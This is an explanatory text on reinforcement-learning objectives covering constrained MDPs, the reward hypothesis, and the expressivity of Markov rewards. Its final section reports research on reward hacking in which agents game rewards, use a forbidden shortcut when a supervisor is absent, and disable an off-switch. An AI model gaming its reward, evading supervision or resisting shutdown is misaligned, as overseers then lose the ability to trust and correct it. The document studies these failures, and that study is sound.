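A limit on expected cost is not just a penalty in another form, although a stricter limit would seem to correspond to a higher penalty. In a small example, the robot makes one choice on each trip, either to rush or to drive slowly. Rushing has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, driving slowly has a reward and cost of 0, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.5. If the robot rushes with probability $p$, its expected reward and expected cost are both $p$. The best policy within the limit is therefore to rush on half of all trips, chosen at random.

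Now replace the limit with a penalty of $\lambda$ points per unit of cost. The expected return is $p-\lambda p=(1-\lambda)p$.

- If $\lambda$ is below 1, the robot should always rush, which breaks the limit.
- If $\lambda$ is above 1, it should never rush, which wastes the permitted cost.
- If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, every policy has a return of 0. The right policy is among the winners, but so are all the wrong ones.

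No penalty makes the right policy the unique optimum. The general argument comes from a blog post by Szepesvári (2020), *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, which builds on a textbook by Eitan Altman. Subtracting a fixed penalty turns the constrained problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, which (with finitely many states and actions) always has an optimal policy that never randomises. In the constrained problem, however, every optimal policy may have to randomise. So even with the correct penalty, a policy that maximises the penalised reward can break the limit or be needlessly cautious. Szepesvári calls this the scalarisation fallacy.

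Szepesvári points out that this randomness raises questions of accountability, for instance when an autonomous car picks between two manoeuvres at random. With $K$ constraints, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most $K$ states, so there is often little randomness. Forbidding it altogether makes the problem computationally hard, because even checking whether any non-random policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for large problems.

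Another weakness is that the limit applies to an average. In the example, the robot stays within its limit even though half of its trips have a cost of 1, which could represent a collision with a person.

### When a penalty is enough

A weighted sum is the right way to state the goal when the objectives have a price. The robot's electricity, for example, costs money, and its owner would pay for more of it if deliveries improved enough.

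A fixed penalty can also enforce a limit of zero, provided that some policy never incurs the penalty. In the delivery example, any collision penalty above 50 makes policy A score higher than policy B. But suppose a policy D also takes 10 minutes and collides once in 10,000 trips. It earns 90 points minus one ten-thousandth of the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 100,000 for A to score higher than D. In a finite problem, some penalty is always large enough, but to find it the designers must know the lowest nonzero collision rate among the possible policies.

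For other limits, the algorithm can adjust the penalty during training, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. In the rushing example, the penalty should settle at 1 and the probability of rushing at one half. Szepesvári found that whether they do depends on how fast the penalty changes relative to the policy. In his simulation of a nearly identical problem, the policy settled on the right mixture when the penalty changed quickly and the policy slowly. With the speeds reversed, the policy kept swinging from one extreme to the other, because one of the extremes is best whenever the penalty isn't 1. He noted that nearly all published methods of this type used the reversed speeds. He also had not seen a complete proof that his own version works.

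All this requires someone to specify the limit. When designers can't, one alternative is the budgeted Markov decision process, which *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes as an extension of the constrained Markov decision process. The algorithm learns a policy for every level of the limit, and the user picks one after seeing the resulting trade-off.

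Another approach is to rank the objectives. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that maximise the most important reward first and use the next one only to choose among the policies that do best on the first. Designers can put safety first without knowing how much safety is attainable. But the ranking is strict, so the robot in the rushing example would never rush. If every route carried even a tiny risk of collision, a robot that ranked safety first would stay in the depot, unless the designers allowed some tolerance. Skalse and colleagues also promise safety only in the policy that the algorithm eventually reaches, not during learning.

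### Several objectives under a limit

A team can use weights and limits together, for example by weighing speed against energy use and setting a separate limit on collisions. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) argue for this division in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that if safety is just another weighted objective, whether the policy is safe depends on whatever weights somebody chose.

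The team has to remove the unsafe policies before finding the Pareto front for speed and energy. Suppose one unsafe policy is the best on both. It dominates every other policy, so it would be the whole front, and deleting it afterward would leave no policies to choose from.

To choose among the safe policies, Li and colleagues use a smoothed relative of Chebyshev scalarisation, which measures how far each objective falls short of the best value that any safe policy can reach. The lunch example shows its advantage over a weighted sum if the robot may mix its two one-sided policies in any proportion. A weighted sum jumps from (10, 0) to (0, 10) as the weights change. Without the smoothing, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the shortfalls select (6, 4), where the weighted shortfalls are equal at 0.6 × 4 = 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Li and colleagues prove that, with randomised policies allowed, every safe Pareto-optimal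 policy is optimal for some positive weights.

Their algorithm also respects the limits during learning, with high probability. It requires a policy already known to stay within the limits by some margin, such as a slow, rule-based controller. Before each episode, it makes a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost. If that estimate is too high, it sometimes runs the safe policy instead. For example, if the limit is 0.5 and the costs are 0.2 for the safe policy and at most 0.8 for the new one, running each with probability one half keeps the expected cost at or below 0.5.

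The "zero constraint violation" in the paper's title therefore refers to expected cost. In this example, the new policy runs in half of the episodes and may incur a cost of 0.8 in each of those. If no safe policy is known beforehand, the algorithm violates the limits somewhat while finding one, but the total violation stays bounded no matter how long training lasts.

### Reporting each objective

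Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested what happens when the weights between a task and its safety constraints change. They used four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Each task had several constraints. The cart, for example, had to stay within part of its track and keep its acceleration low, and the pole had to move slowly when nearly upright. The agent's reward at each step was

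$$r_m=(1-\alpha)\,r_b+\alpha\,r_c$$

where $r_b$ is the reward for the task, $r_c$ is the number of constraints satisfied at that step, and $\alpha$ is a coefficient between 0 and 1. They trained two leading algorithms with different values of $\alpha$.

As $\alpha$ increased, the agents soon began to respect the constraints, but task performance dropped quickly when $\alpha$ increased too far. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call the mixture naive and use it to illustrate how goals conflict.

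The total reward $r_m$ would have been useless for comparing these agents. Changing $\alpha$ changes the unit of measurement, so a higher total at $\alpha=0.8$ than at $\alpha=0.2$ does not mean a better policy. The term $r_c$ is itself a sum, so an agent that breaks the track limit gets the same score as one that breaks the acceleration limit. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore plotted the task reward and the violations of each constraint separately.

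They recommend this for evaluation in general. If the reward is a weighted sum of $K$ components, the evaluator should report the return on each component:

$$\boldsymbol{J}^{\text{multi}}(\pi)=\left(\sum_{t} r_j(s_t,a_t)\right)_{1\le j\le K}$$

The weights do not appear in this formula, so readers who disagree with the designers about how heavily to penalize a collision can apply their own. Computing it requires a record of each component but no extra test runs. It also works with more objectives than a plot of the Pareto front, which becomes hard to use beyond two or three. For the delivery robot, the vectors are (1, −20, 0) and (1, −10, −0.2), which show the collisions that were hidden when both policies scored 80.

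A per-objective return is still usually an average. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest also analysing each group of users, tasks or robots separately. If all of policy B's collisions happen on one floor that receives a quarter of the parcels, B collides on 80% of its trips there.

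## Which goals a scalar reward can express

No weighted sum singled out the balanced lunch policy or the policy of rushing on half of all trips, but perhaps another formula would. Designers can use any formula that turns what happens at each step into a number. Theorists have studied which goals such formulas can express, mostly for rewards that are scalar (a single number) and Markov (dependent only on the latest state, action and next state).

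### Three readings of the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines, having a goal or purpose of any kind amounts to seeking the highest expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time.

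Whether he is right depends on what it takes for a reward to match a goal:

- In the optimum reading, some reward makes the desired policy the best one.
- In the ranking reading, some reward puts all policies in the right order, including the mediocre ones.
- In the practical reading, designers can find such a reward with the knowledge they have.

A scalar reward can almost trivially express a goal if that only means making the desired policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a Markov reward can make any policy optimal if the policy never randomises and depends only on the current state. For example, designers can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action that policy would choose, and 0 otherwise.

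Writing this reward, however, requires already knowing the right action in every state. The reward also ranks other policies badly. Over 300 steps, a robot that copies the ideal policy 290 times and rams people on the other 10 steps scores 290, while a robot that takes a harmless detour and copies it only 200 times scores 200.

Skalse and Abate prefer to require that the reward rank imperfect policies correctly, because training on a complex task rarely reaches the optimum. Researchers rely on the reward meeting this requirement whenever they compare the returns of two trained agents.

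### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to an agent, Bob, through a reward. Alice can describe her task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories. For example, a ranking of trajectories could express a wish to reach the goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, an intermediate point within 20.

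For each kind of description, they prove that some task in some environment has no matching Markov reward. Their clearest example has two states and two actions, and accepts only the policies that choose a different action in each state. The parcel robot faces the same task if it passes two storerooms on each round and should take a spare battery from exactly one of them. Its state records only which storeroom it is at. At the first storeroom, taking a battery earns $a$ and driving past earns $b$. At the second, the rewards are $c$ and $d$.

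| Takes a battery from | Acceptable | Return |
|---|---|---|
| First storeroom only | Yes | $a+d$ |
| Second storeroom only | Yes | $b+c$ |
| Both | No | $a+c$ |
| Neither | No | $b+d$ |

The two acceptable returns add up to $a+b+c+d$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies score 10, the two unacceptable ones average 10, so at least one of them scores 10 or more. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks $c$ and $d$ by the same factor in every row.

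Another of the paper's examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If the state is only the agent's position, the reward can depend on whether the agent moves left, but not on whether it repeats its previous direction.

To see how common such cases are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 sets at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no matching reward, and the share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their goals at random, so the exact shares are a poor guide to practice.

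If the environment is finite and fully known, an efficient algorithm can find a matching reward or show that none exists. It computes how often each policy visits each state, then solves a set of linear inequalities that require the acceptable policies to score higher than their near neighbours.

Abel and colleagues tested their reward-design algorithm on a textbook grid with a flag and a fire, where 35% of moves slip sideways. The usual reward is +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire. They counted only two very cautious policies as acceptable, both of which choose a safe sideways action next to the fire and rely on slips to make progress. With the algorithm's reward, the agent quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward, it settled on slightly different behaviour, because that reward did not express so much caution.

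The algorithm needs a list of acceptable policies and an exact model of the environment, which designers rarely have. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a matching reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Designers who don't know which building their robot will work in may therefore be unable to write a correct reward, even if a correct reward exists for each building.

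### The axioms behind the hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues ask what conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are records of everything the agent observed and did, and between lotteries over histories. They prove that such a preference matches the expected return of some Markov reward exactly when it satisfies five axioms. The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of expected utility theory.

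1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. An owner who simply can't compare an hour's delay with a bruised shin fails this test.
2. Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Independence: a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
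5. Temporal γ-indifference: an earlier step may shrink the difference in value between two futures by a fixed factor, but it may not reverse their order.

Written with a utility function $u$ over histories, the fifth axiom is

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big]$$

where $t\cdot A$ means step $t$ followed by future $A$, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. The battery task violates this axiom. After taking a battery from the first storeroom, the robot should drive past the second, but after driving past the first, it should take one from the second. The earlier step reverses the order of the two futures.

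A strict safety-first goal violates continuity. Suppose A is a fast trip without a collision, B is a slow trip without a collision and C is a collision. If safety always comes first, B is better than any lottery between A and C that has any chance of C, however small. If that chance is zero, the lottery is just A, which is better than B. So no lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B, although continuity requires one.

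A goal that sets a limit on an average can violate independence. In an example adapted from Bowling and colleagues, a rushed trip earns 1 point and lowers a safety balance by 1, while a slow trip earns nothing and raises the balance by 1. The average balance must not be negative. Plan A is to toss a coin between rushing and driving slowly, which gives an average of 0.5 points and a balance of 0. Plan B is to rush every time, which breaks the limit, so A is better.

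Now suppose that before each trip another coin flip determines whether the robot follows its plan or drives slowly. With plan A, the robot earns 0.25 on average. With plan B, it earns 0.5 on average and has an average balance of 0, so plan B is now allowed and is better than plan A.

A defender of independence can object that when the coin tells the robot to follow its plan, the robot faces the original choice, and its designers have already said that A is better. But a limit on an average is an intelligible goal, and regulators who cap a fleet's average emissions want this kind of trade between trips. Bowling and colleagues identify what people commit to by relying on the reward hypothesis, without declaring it true or false.

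### Rankings by several objectives

Skalse and Abate applied the ranking reading to goals with several objectives. Such a goal ranks policies by their expected returns $J_1,\dots,J_k$ on $k$ separate rewards. They prove that if any Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too:

$$R(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,R_i(s,a)$$

A cleverer formula therefore gains nothing. The underlying reason is that expected return is itself a sum, in which $m_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times (discounted, if the task uses discounting) that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$:

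$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} m_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

The reward sets a price for each visit, and that price cannot depend on how the policy divides its other visits.

To see the effect, let the lunch robot choose a floor at random each morning, the first with probability $p$. The floors then get $10p$ and $10(1-p)$ lunches a day on average. Any expected return is a straight line in $p$, because it mixes the return of serving the first floor with that of serving the second. Many sensible goals don't follow a straight line:

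- A worst-objective goal maximises the smaller of the two averages. It rises until $p=0.5$ and then falls.
- A threshold goal might require an average of 6 lunches on the first floor. All policies below $p=0.6$ fail equally and all others pass equally, so the score is flat, jumps once and is flat again.

For a similar reason, a scalar reward cannot express a limit, as in the rushing example. It also cannot express lexicographic goals, which use a second objective only to break ties on the first, because randomised policies can differ by arbitrarily little on the first objective. However small the weight on the second objective, it will decide the order of some pair of policies that differ slightly on the first.

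Each type of goal has degenerate cases that a reward can express. For example, if the second floor always gets fewer lunches than the first, the worst objective is always the second floor's lunches, so rewarding those lunches is enough. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 result that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

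Under the theorem's strict standard, the reward must order every pair of policies correctly, including randomised ones that nobody would use. A large enough penalty can still make a safe policy optimal in a finite problem. Skalse and Abate also leave open how much is lost when a scalar reward only approximates a goal, and the loss may often be small.

Convex reinforcement learning scores a policy's visit counts $m_\pi$ directly, and the score can be a nonlinear function of them. Suppose a patrol robot should divide its night evenly between two halls. If ordinary reward is higher in one hall, the robot maximizes its return by staying there all night. If the reward is the same in both, every division of the night gets the same return. An algorithm can get around this during training by repeatedly raising the reward for the neglected hall. But once the two rewards are equal, the return is the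 same for an even split as for a night in one hall, so it can't be used to evaluate whether the robot divided its time evenly.

### Caution about risk

Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, but a cautious designer might prefer the guaranteed 5.

Economists describe such caution with a concave utility function, which flattens as the total grows. If utility is the square root of the total, the sure 5 has a utility of about 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of half of 3.32, or 1.66. If the task is a single bet, the designers can use these square roots as the rewards.

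In a longer task, the robot might earn 11 points one at a time. The square roots of the individual rewards add up to 11, but the square root of the total is 3.32. The correct reward for the next point depends on how many points the robot already has, and a Markov reward on the original state can't depend on that total.

Skalse and Abate prove a more general result for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards order all conceivable trajectories the same way, their returns differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. A Markov reward therefore cannot express the standard risk-averse utility functions. There are exceptions in environments that permit only some trajectories, such as a tree-shaped one that never returns to an earlier state. But designers need detailed knowledge of the environment to use these exceptions, and the resulting reward may fail in other environments.

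### Goals about what could happen

The instruction "You should always be able to return to the start" concerns what a robot can do, so the robot can obey it without ever returning. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal and appear to be the first to treat them systematically in reinforcement learning.

In one known building, a reward can express the goal that the robot should always be able to get back. The designers find every state from which it can't and attach a penalty to that state. But suppose a certain door stays unlocked in one building and locks behind the robot in another. Going through the door should carry a penalty only in the second building, yet a fixed reward assigns the same number in both. Skalse and Abate prove that any modal goal has a matching reward in each particular environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the goal doesn't really depend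 on what is possible.

Modal goals matter for safety because hazards in Leveson's sense, like modal goals, depend on what could happen. Skalse and Abate suggest that avoiding risky states, not just harmful ones, would make an agent less vulnerable to errors in the simulator that trained it. They also point out that research on side effects can be naturally described in modal terms.

### Adding history to the state

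A reward that depends only on the latest step cannot express several of these goals. Designers can add the missing information to the state, which is called state augmentation. In the battery task, they can record whether the robot already carries a spare, then give 1 point for the first battery and deduct 1 for a second. Both acceptable policies now score 1, and the other two score 0.

For risk-averse goals, they can add the total so far, $G_t$, and pay the change in its utility:

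$$r_t=u(G_t)-u(G_{t-1})$$

With the square root as the utility, going from 9 points to 16 gives a reward of 4 − 3 = 1. The rewards over an episode add up to the utility of the final total minus the utility of the starting total, which is zero here. Bowling and colleagues use the same construction with the entire history in place of the total, and show that it works for every goal that satisfies the first four axioms.

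Adding history to the state increases the number of possible states. If the robot has 1,000 possible positions and needs running totals for three objectives, each rounded to 100 levels, it has a billion states to learn about. Storing complete histories is worse, since an agent with five actions can choose among almost ten million sequences in 10 steps. Bowling and colleagues warn that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute a reward based on the whole history.

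Augmenting the state also does not help with goals that concern many episodes together. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If its designers want a high average total but heavily penalise variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. If the state includes the first number, a reward can make this policy optimal.

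However, a scalar reward cannot express the full ranking. Suppose the score is the mean minus four times the variance. A sure 0 scores 0 and a sure 1 scores 1, but a fair coin toss between them scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5. This score ranks the toss below both sure outcomes, whereas the expected return of a toss always lies between the returns of its two outcomes.

| Goal | Can a reward on the original state rank policies correctly? | Can a reward on a state with history? |
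|---|---|---|
| Take exactly one battery | No | Yes |
| Risk-averse utility of each episode's total | Usually not | Yes |
| Lunches on the worse-served floor, scored each day | Usually not | Yes |
| Worse of the two floors' long-run averages | No | No |
| Limit on average cost | No | No |
| Ability to return, in any building | No | Only if the state also describes the building |

Designers could turn a long-run goal into a single-episode goal by treating a whole month as one episode. The agent would then need to track the month's totals and would get only one complete example per month.

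Another option is to use several rewards instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that they can always characterise a chosen set of deterministic policies. For the battery task, it's enough to count batteries and require at least one and at most one.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies that each can produce. Two of them are reward machines, which track the stage a task has reached, and linear temporal logic, whose formulas use terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Each can express a task that the other can't. Some of the 17 can express everything that certain others can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise these more expressive ones in general. They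 advise practitioners to choose a method that suits the task.

### "Reward is enough" and its critics

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, make a related claim about intelligence. Sutton is one of the paper's four authors, but a footnote separates its hypothesis from his earlier one. They propose that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Their argument has four main premises:

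1. Rewards can represent a wide variety of goals.
2. In a rich environment, even a simple reward demands many abilities. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals.
3. An agent that keeps improving its reward must eventually acquire whatever abilities its environment repeatedly demands.
4. Maximising cumulative reward is the general problem, and a solution to it also solves special cases such as learning with several objectives.

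Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go, and the same algorithm also learned chess. They offer no guarantee about how quickly an agent would learn in richer settings, and they call the step from games to general intelligence a conjecture.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agree that a scalar reward can produce some abilities, including knowledge and imitation. But they reject the first premise as Silver and colleagues use it, because weighted sums miss some of the best compromises between objectives and no scalar can represent a lexicographic order.

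Silver and colleagues can reasonably reply that their hypothesis requires only that some rewards produce intelligence, so it could be true even if no reward expresses some goals. Their formal model also lets the reward depend on the entire history, so they can correctly claim that a scalar represents risk-averse utilities. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't refute this claim because it concerns Markov rewards. Their model still doesn't cover limits on long-run averages.

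Vamplew and colleagues also dispute that scalar reward is the general case. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors also cover scalars, but not the reverse. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent must eventually choose one action, so something has to settle conflicts between objectives, but they would keep that decision in a separate utility function that people can change. If complaints lead the building's owner to double the penalty for bumps, a robot that has learned about time and bumps separately can adapt almost at once, whereas one that has only ever received totals has to learn again.

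Their biological argument is weaker. They write that evolution selects for reproduction, but animals have separate drives for food, water and social contact. Even if the brain compares these drives on a common scale, their weights change with context, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. But a scalar reward can depend on the state, and the state can include hunger, so the evidence counts more against fixed weights than against scalar reward.

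Vamplew and colleagues argue that scalar reward would be a bad choice for safety even if it were enough. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns 1 point for each round pebble and eventually invents technology and founds a company to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. They propose that overseers regularly review and adjust an agent's trade-offs, which is easier when the overseers can see each objective. They also want an agent to hand over to a person, or shut down safely, when it is too uncertain about which trade-off people would want.

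Silver and colleagues don't discuss safety, so they don't answer this part of the case. It is still incomplete, because separate objectives make a bad trade-off visible but don't add an objective that nobody thought of. A robot with a reward vector that covers delivery, time and bumps still breaks the vase. Vamplew and colleagues concede that their approach might not keep a superhuman system under control.

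Other critics object to the hypothesis as an explanation of intelligence. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) argues that maximising reward fails to explain many activities associated with intelligence, including language and learning. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis too vague to mean much. Neither objection depends on whether reward is a scalar.

### Scoring a policy when no reward fits

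A training algorithm usually needs a reward as it goes along, but an evaluator can wait until all the test episodes are over and then calculate whatever the goal requires. For the worst-served floor, the evaluator averages the lunches on each floor and reports the smaller number. For a limit, the evaluator compares the average cost with the limit. To check whether the robot can always return, testers can stop it at various points and see whether it gets back. These calculations are simple, even though no Markov reward on the original state ranks policies the same way across all buildings.

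An evaluation measure built like a reward has the same restrictions. For example, a hidden performance function that adds up points at each step can't express a limit on an average either. The same applies to many learned rewards. Subramani and colleagues note that reward models in much earlier work score one transition at a time, so people who train them assume, often implicitly, that a Markov reward can express what the raters want. If that assumption is false, collecting more ratings won't make the model able to express it.

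Goals such as minimizing travel time, reducing electricity bills and maximizing the probability of winning a game fit the axioms, and a return can rank policies for them correctly. But designers may still write the wrong reward even when a theorem guarantees that a correct one exists. In the food-and-water experiment by Booth and colleagues, a correct reward existed, but more than half of the participants submitted an incorrect one.

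## High return with unintended behaviour

When designers specify the wrong reward, the agent's return doesn't show the mistake, because it is the sum of that same reward. The agent can score very well while doing something nobody wanted. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for obtaining high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. "Specification gaming" and "reward gaming" mean much the same. To notice it, an evaluator has to use another score or watch what the agent does.

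### Two scores for one agent

In five of the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues, the visible reward differs from the hidden performance function, which makes them specification problems. Each grid is at most 10 by 10 squares, and the agent moves up, down, left or right for up to 100 steps. By default, it loses 1 point per step, and it gains 50 points for reaching the goal square if there is one.

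Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each grid. They repeated the training 20 times with different random seeds, dropped the worst quarter of the runs, and plotted the return beside the performance score.

| Environment | What the reward counts | What the performance function counts | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Arrow squares entered in the right direction | Progress around the track | Both moved back and forth |
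| Tomato watering | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes that really are watered | Both put a bucket over their head, which made every tomato look watered |
| Side effects | Reaching the goal quickly | The same, minus 5 or 10 points for pushing a box where the agent can't move it back | Both ignored what happened to the box |
| Absent supervisor | Reaching the goal quickly, minus 30 points for using a forbidden shortcut while a supervisor is present | The same, but the penalty always applies | Both used the shortcut when the supervisor was away |
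| Off-switch | Reaching the goal quickly | The same, in episodes without an interruption | A2C disabled the off-switch and Rainbow didn't |

In the first four environments, both algorithms earned a high return but a poor performance score. In one of them, a supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see which half. Leike and colleagues compare the agent's behaviour to that of the diesel cars in the emissions scandal, which behaved differently when they detected a test.

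The off-switch result is less clear-cut. In a corridor, a mechanism halts the agent half the time, and the agent then loses a point per step until the episode ends. The agent can avoid this by taking a detour to a button that disables the mechanism. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour takes 14. The direct route earns 40 points half the time and −100 otherwise, for an average of −30, while the detour always earns 36.

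A2C learned to press the button that disables the off-switch. Rainbow ignored the button, as theory predicted, but only after Leike and colleagues changed how it learns from interrupted moves. Disabling the off-switch made a difference of only 4 points on the plots, so a reader who looked only at the performance score could easily miss this behaviour, although many people would consider it the most worrying of the five.

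### The boat race

The boat race reproduces a fault in the video game CoastRunners, where an agent steered its boat in circles to collect bonus items instead of following the course. In the gridworld version, the track is a ring of eight squares with an arrow on every second square. The agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow square in the direction of the arrow and loses 1 point per step.

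Suppose the boat starts just before an arrow. It steps onto the arrow square and gains 3 − 1 = 2 points. If it sails on, it loses 1 point on the next square, which has no arrow, and reaches another arrow on the step after that. If it instead steps back to where it started, it also loses 1 point and can then enter the same arrow square again. A boat that keeps moving back and forth therefore receives the same rewards as one that keeps sailing forward.

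| Steps taken | Return, sailing round | Return, back and forth | Laps, sailing round | Laps, back and forth |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 0 |

No policy can earn more than 50 points, so a learning curve that rises to 50 and stays there looks like complete success to an engineer who sees only the curve. Longer training or a better algorithm wouldn't correct the behaviour, because the boat that goes nowhere already earns the highest possible return.

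The reward did not favour either behaviour, since both earn the same amount. Moving back and forth is probably easier to discover, because the agent has to learn only two moves instead of a full lap.

### Whether the hidden score is unfair

The objection that it is unfair to judge an agent by a hidden score is strongest for the tomato agent. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is supposed to distinguish a bucket that merely blocks its view from an ingenious way to water all the plants at once, like turning on a sprinkler.

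This defence of the algorithms is right. Leike and colleagues agree that nobody designed A2C or Rainbow for such problems and that the poor scores aren't the agents' fault. But an owner who relies on the return to judge whether the tomatoes have water will still be misled.

Leike and colleagues also point out that training encourages an agent to overcome robustness problems, because a more robust agent usually earns more reward. But a faulty reward does not encourage the agent to correct the fault.

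"AI Safety Gridworlds" describes some early progress toward agents that follow a reward in spirit rather than to the letter. In one formal framework, an agent can learn about the rewards of states other than the one it is in. In the paper's tomato-watering example, entering a bucket makes every plant look watered. An agent with this information could discover, from outside the bucket, that the plants are still dry when it is inside.

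### When two rewards disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designers want, from the proxy, which is the stand-in that the agent maximises. Two rewards with expected returns $J_1$ and $J_2$ are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

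$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises one expected return and lowers the other. In the boat race, let $\pi$ be the policy of sailing six laps and then standing still, and let $\pi'$ be the policy of moving back and forth. Under $\pi$, the boat enters 24 arrow squares and earns 72 − 100 = −28 points. Switching to $\pi'$ raises the return from −28 to 50 and lowers the number of laps from six to zero.

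If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a designer can raise the proxy return without lowering the true return. Skalse and colleagues illustrate how hard it is to meet this condition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy omits only the kitchen and the robot always cleans the same set of rooms, the omission is harmless, because no set scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward than another. If the proxy also omits the bedroom, the rewards become hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

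Even the harmless omission causes trouble if the robot can randomise. Compare two policies:

| Policy | Expected proxy return | Expected true return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean only the kitchen every day | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the whole house one day in six, at random, and otherwise do nothing | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The lazy robot does better on the proxy and worse on the true reward. A general way to find such pairs is to mix the best policy, which cleans everything, with the worst, which cleans nothing, following the best with probability $\lambda$ and the worst with probability $1-\lambda$. This mixture has a true return of $3\lambda$ and a proxy return of $2\lambda$. It matches the kitchen policy's true return at $\lambda=1/3$ and its proxy return at $\lambda=0$. Any mixture in between, such as $\lambda=1/6$, does worse than the kitchen policy on the true reward and better on the proxy.

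The two values of $\lambda$ are equal only if the proxy and the true reward place the kitchen policy at the same point on the scale from worst to best. When all policies are available, the two rewards never disagree only if this holds for every policy, which means they rank all policies identically. The only exception is when one of the rewards gives every policy the same return, which makes it useless for training.

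The mixing argument assumes that the robot can pick a whole plan at random and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that randomise separately in each state. The result also holds when we consider only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. With a finite set of policies, however, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is very strict. It counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, however small, even about policies that no algorithm would ever find. An agent that learns to wash dishes will not accidentally solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward function ranks that outcome wrongly. Only experiments can show how often a hackable proxy is actually hacked.

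### More capable agents, lower true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan and colleagues (2022) built four environments and wrote nine proxies for the true rewards. They varied how capable the agents were by changing the size of their neural networks, how finely they could control their actions, the noise in their observations and their training time.

More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. The true reward fell in five of nine settings, and in four the behaviour changed suddenly as the agents became more capable.

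In one environment, a policy controls a car that has to merge onto a busy road. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Policies with small networks merged, while those with large networks stopped the car before it reached the main road, because merging slows the other cars. Suppose nine cars drive at 30 metres per second, but all ten drive at 25 if the tenth merges. The average speed is 25 if the tenth car merges and 27 if it stands still, so stopping earns a higher reward even though that car never completes its journey.

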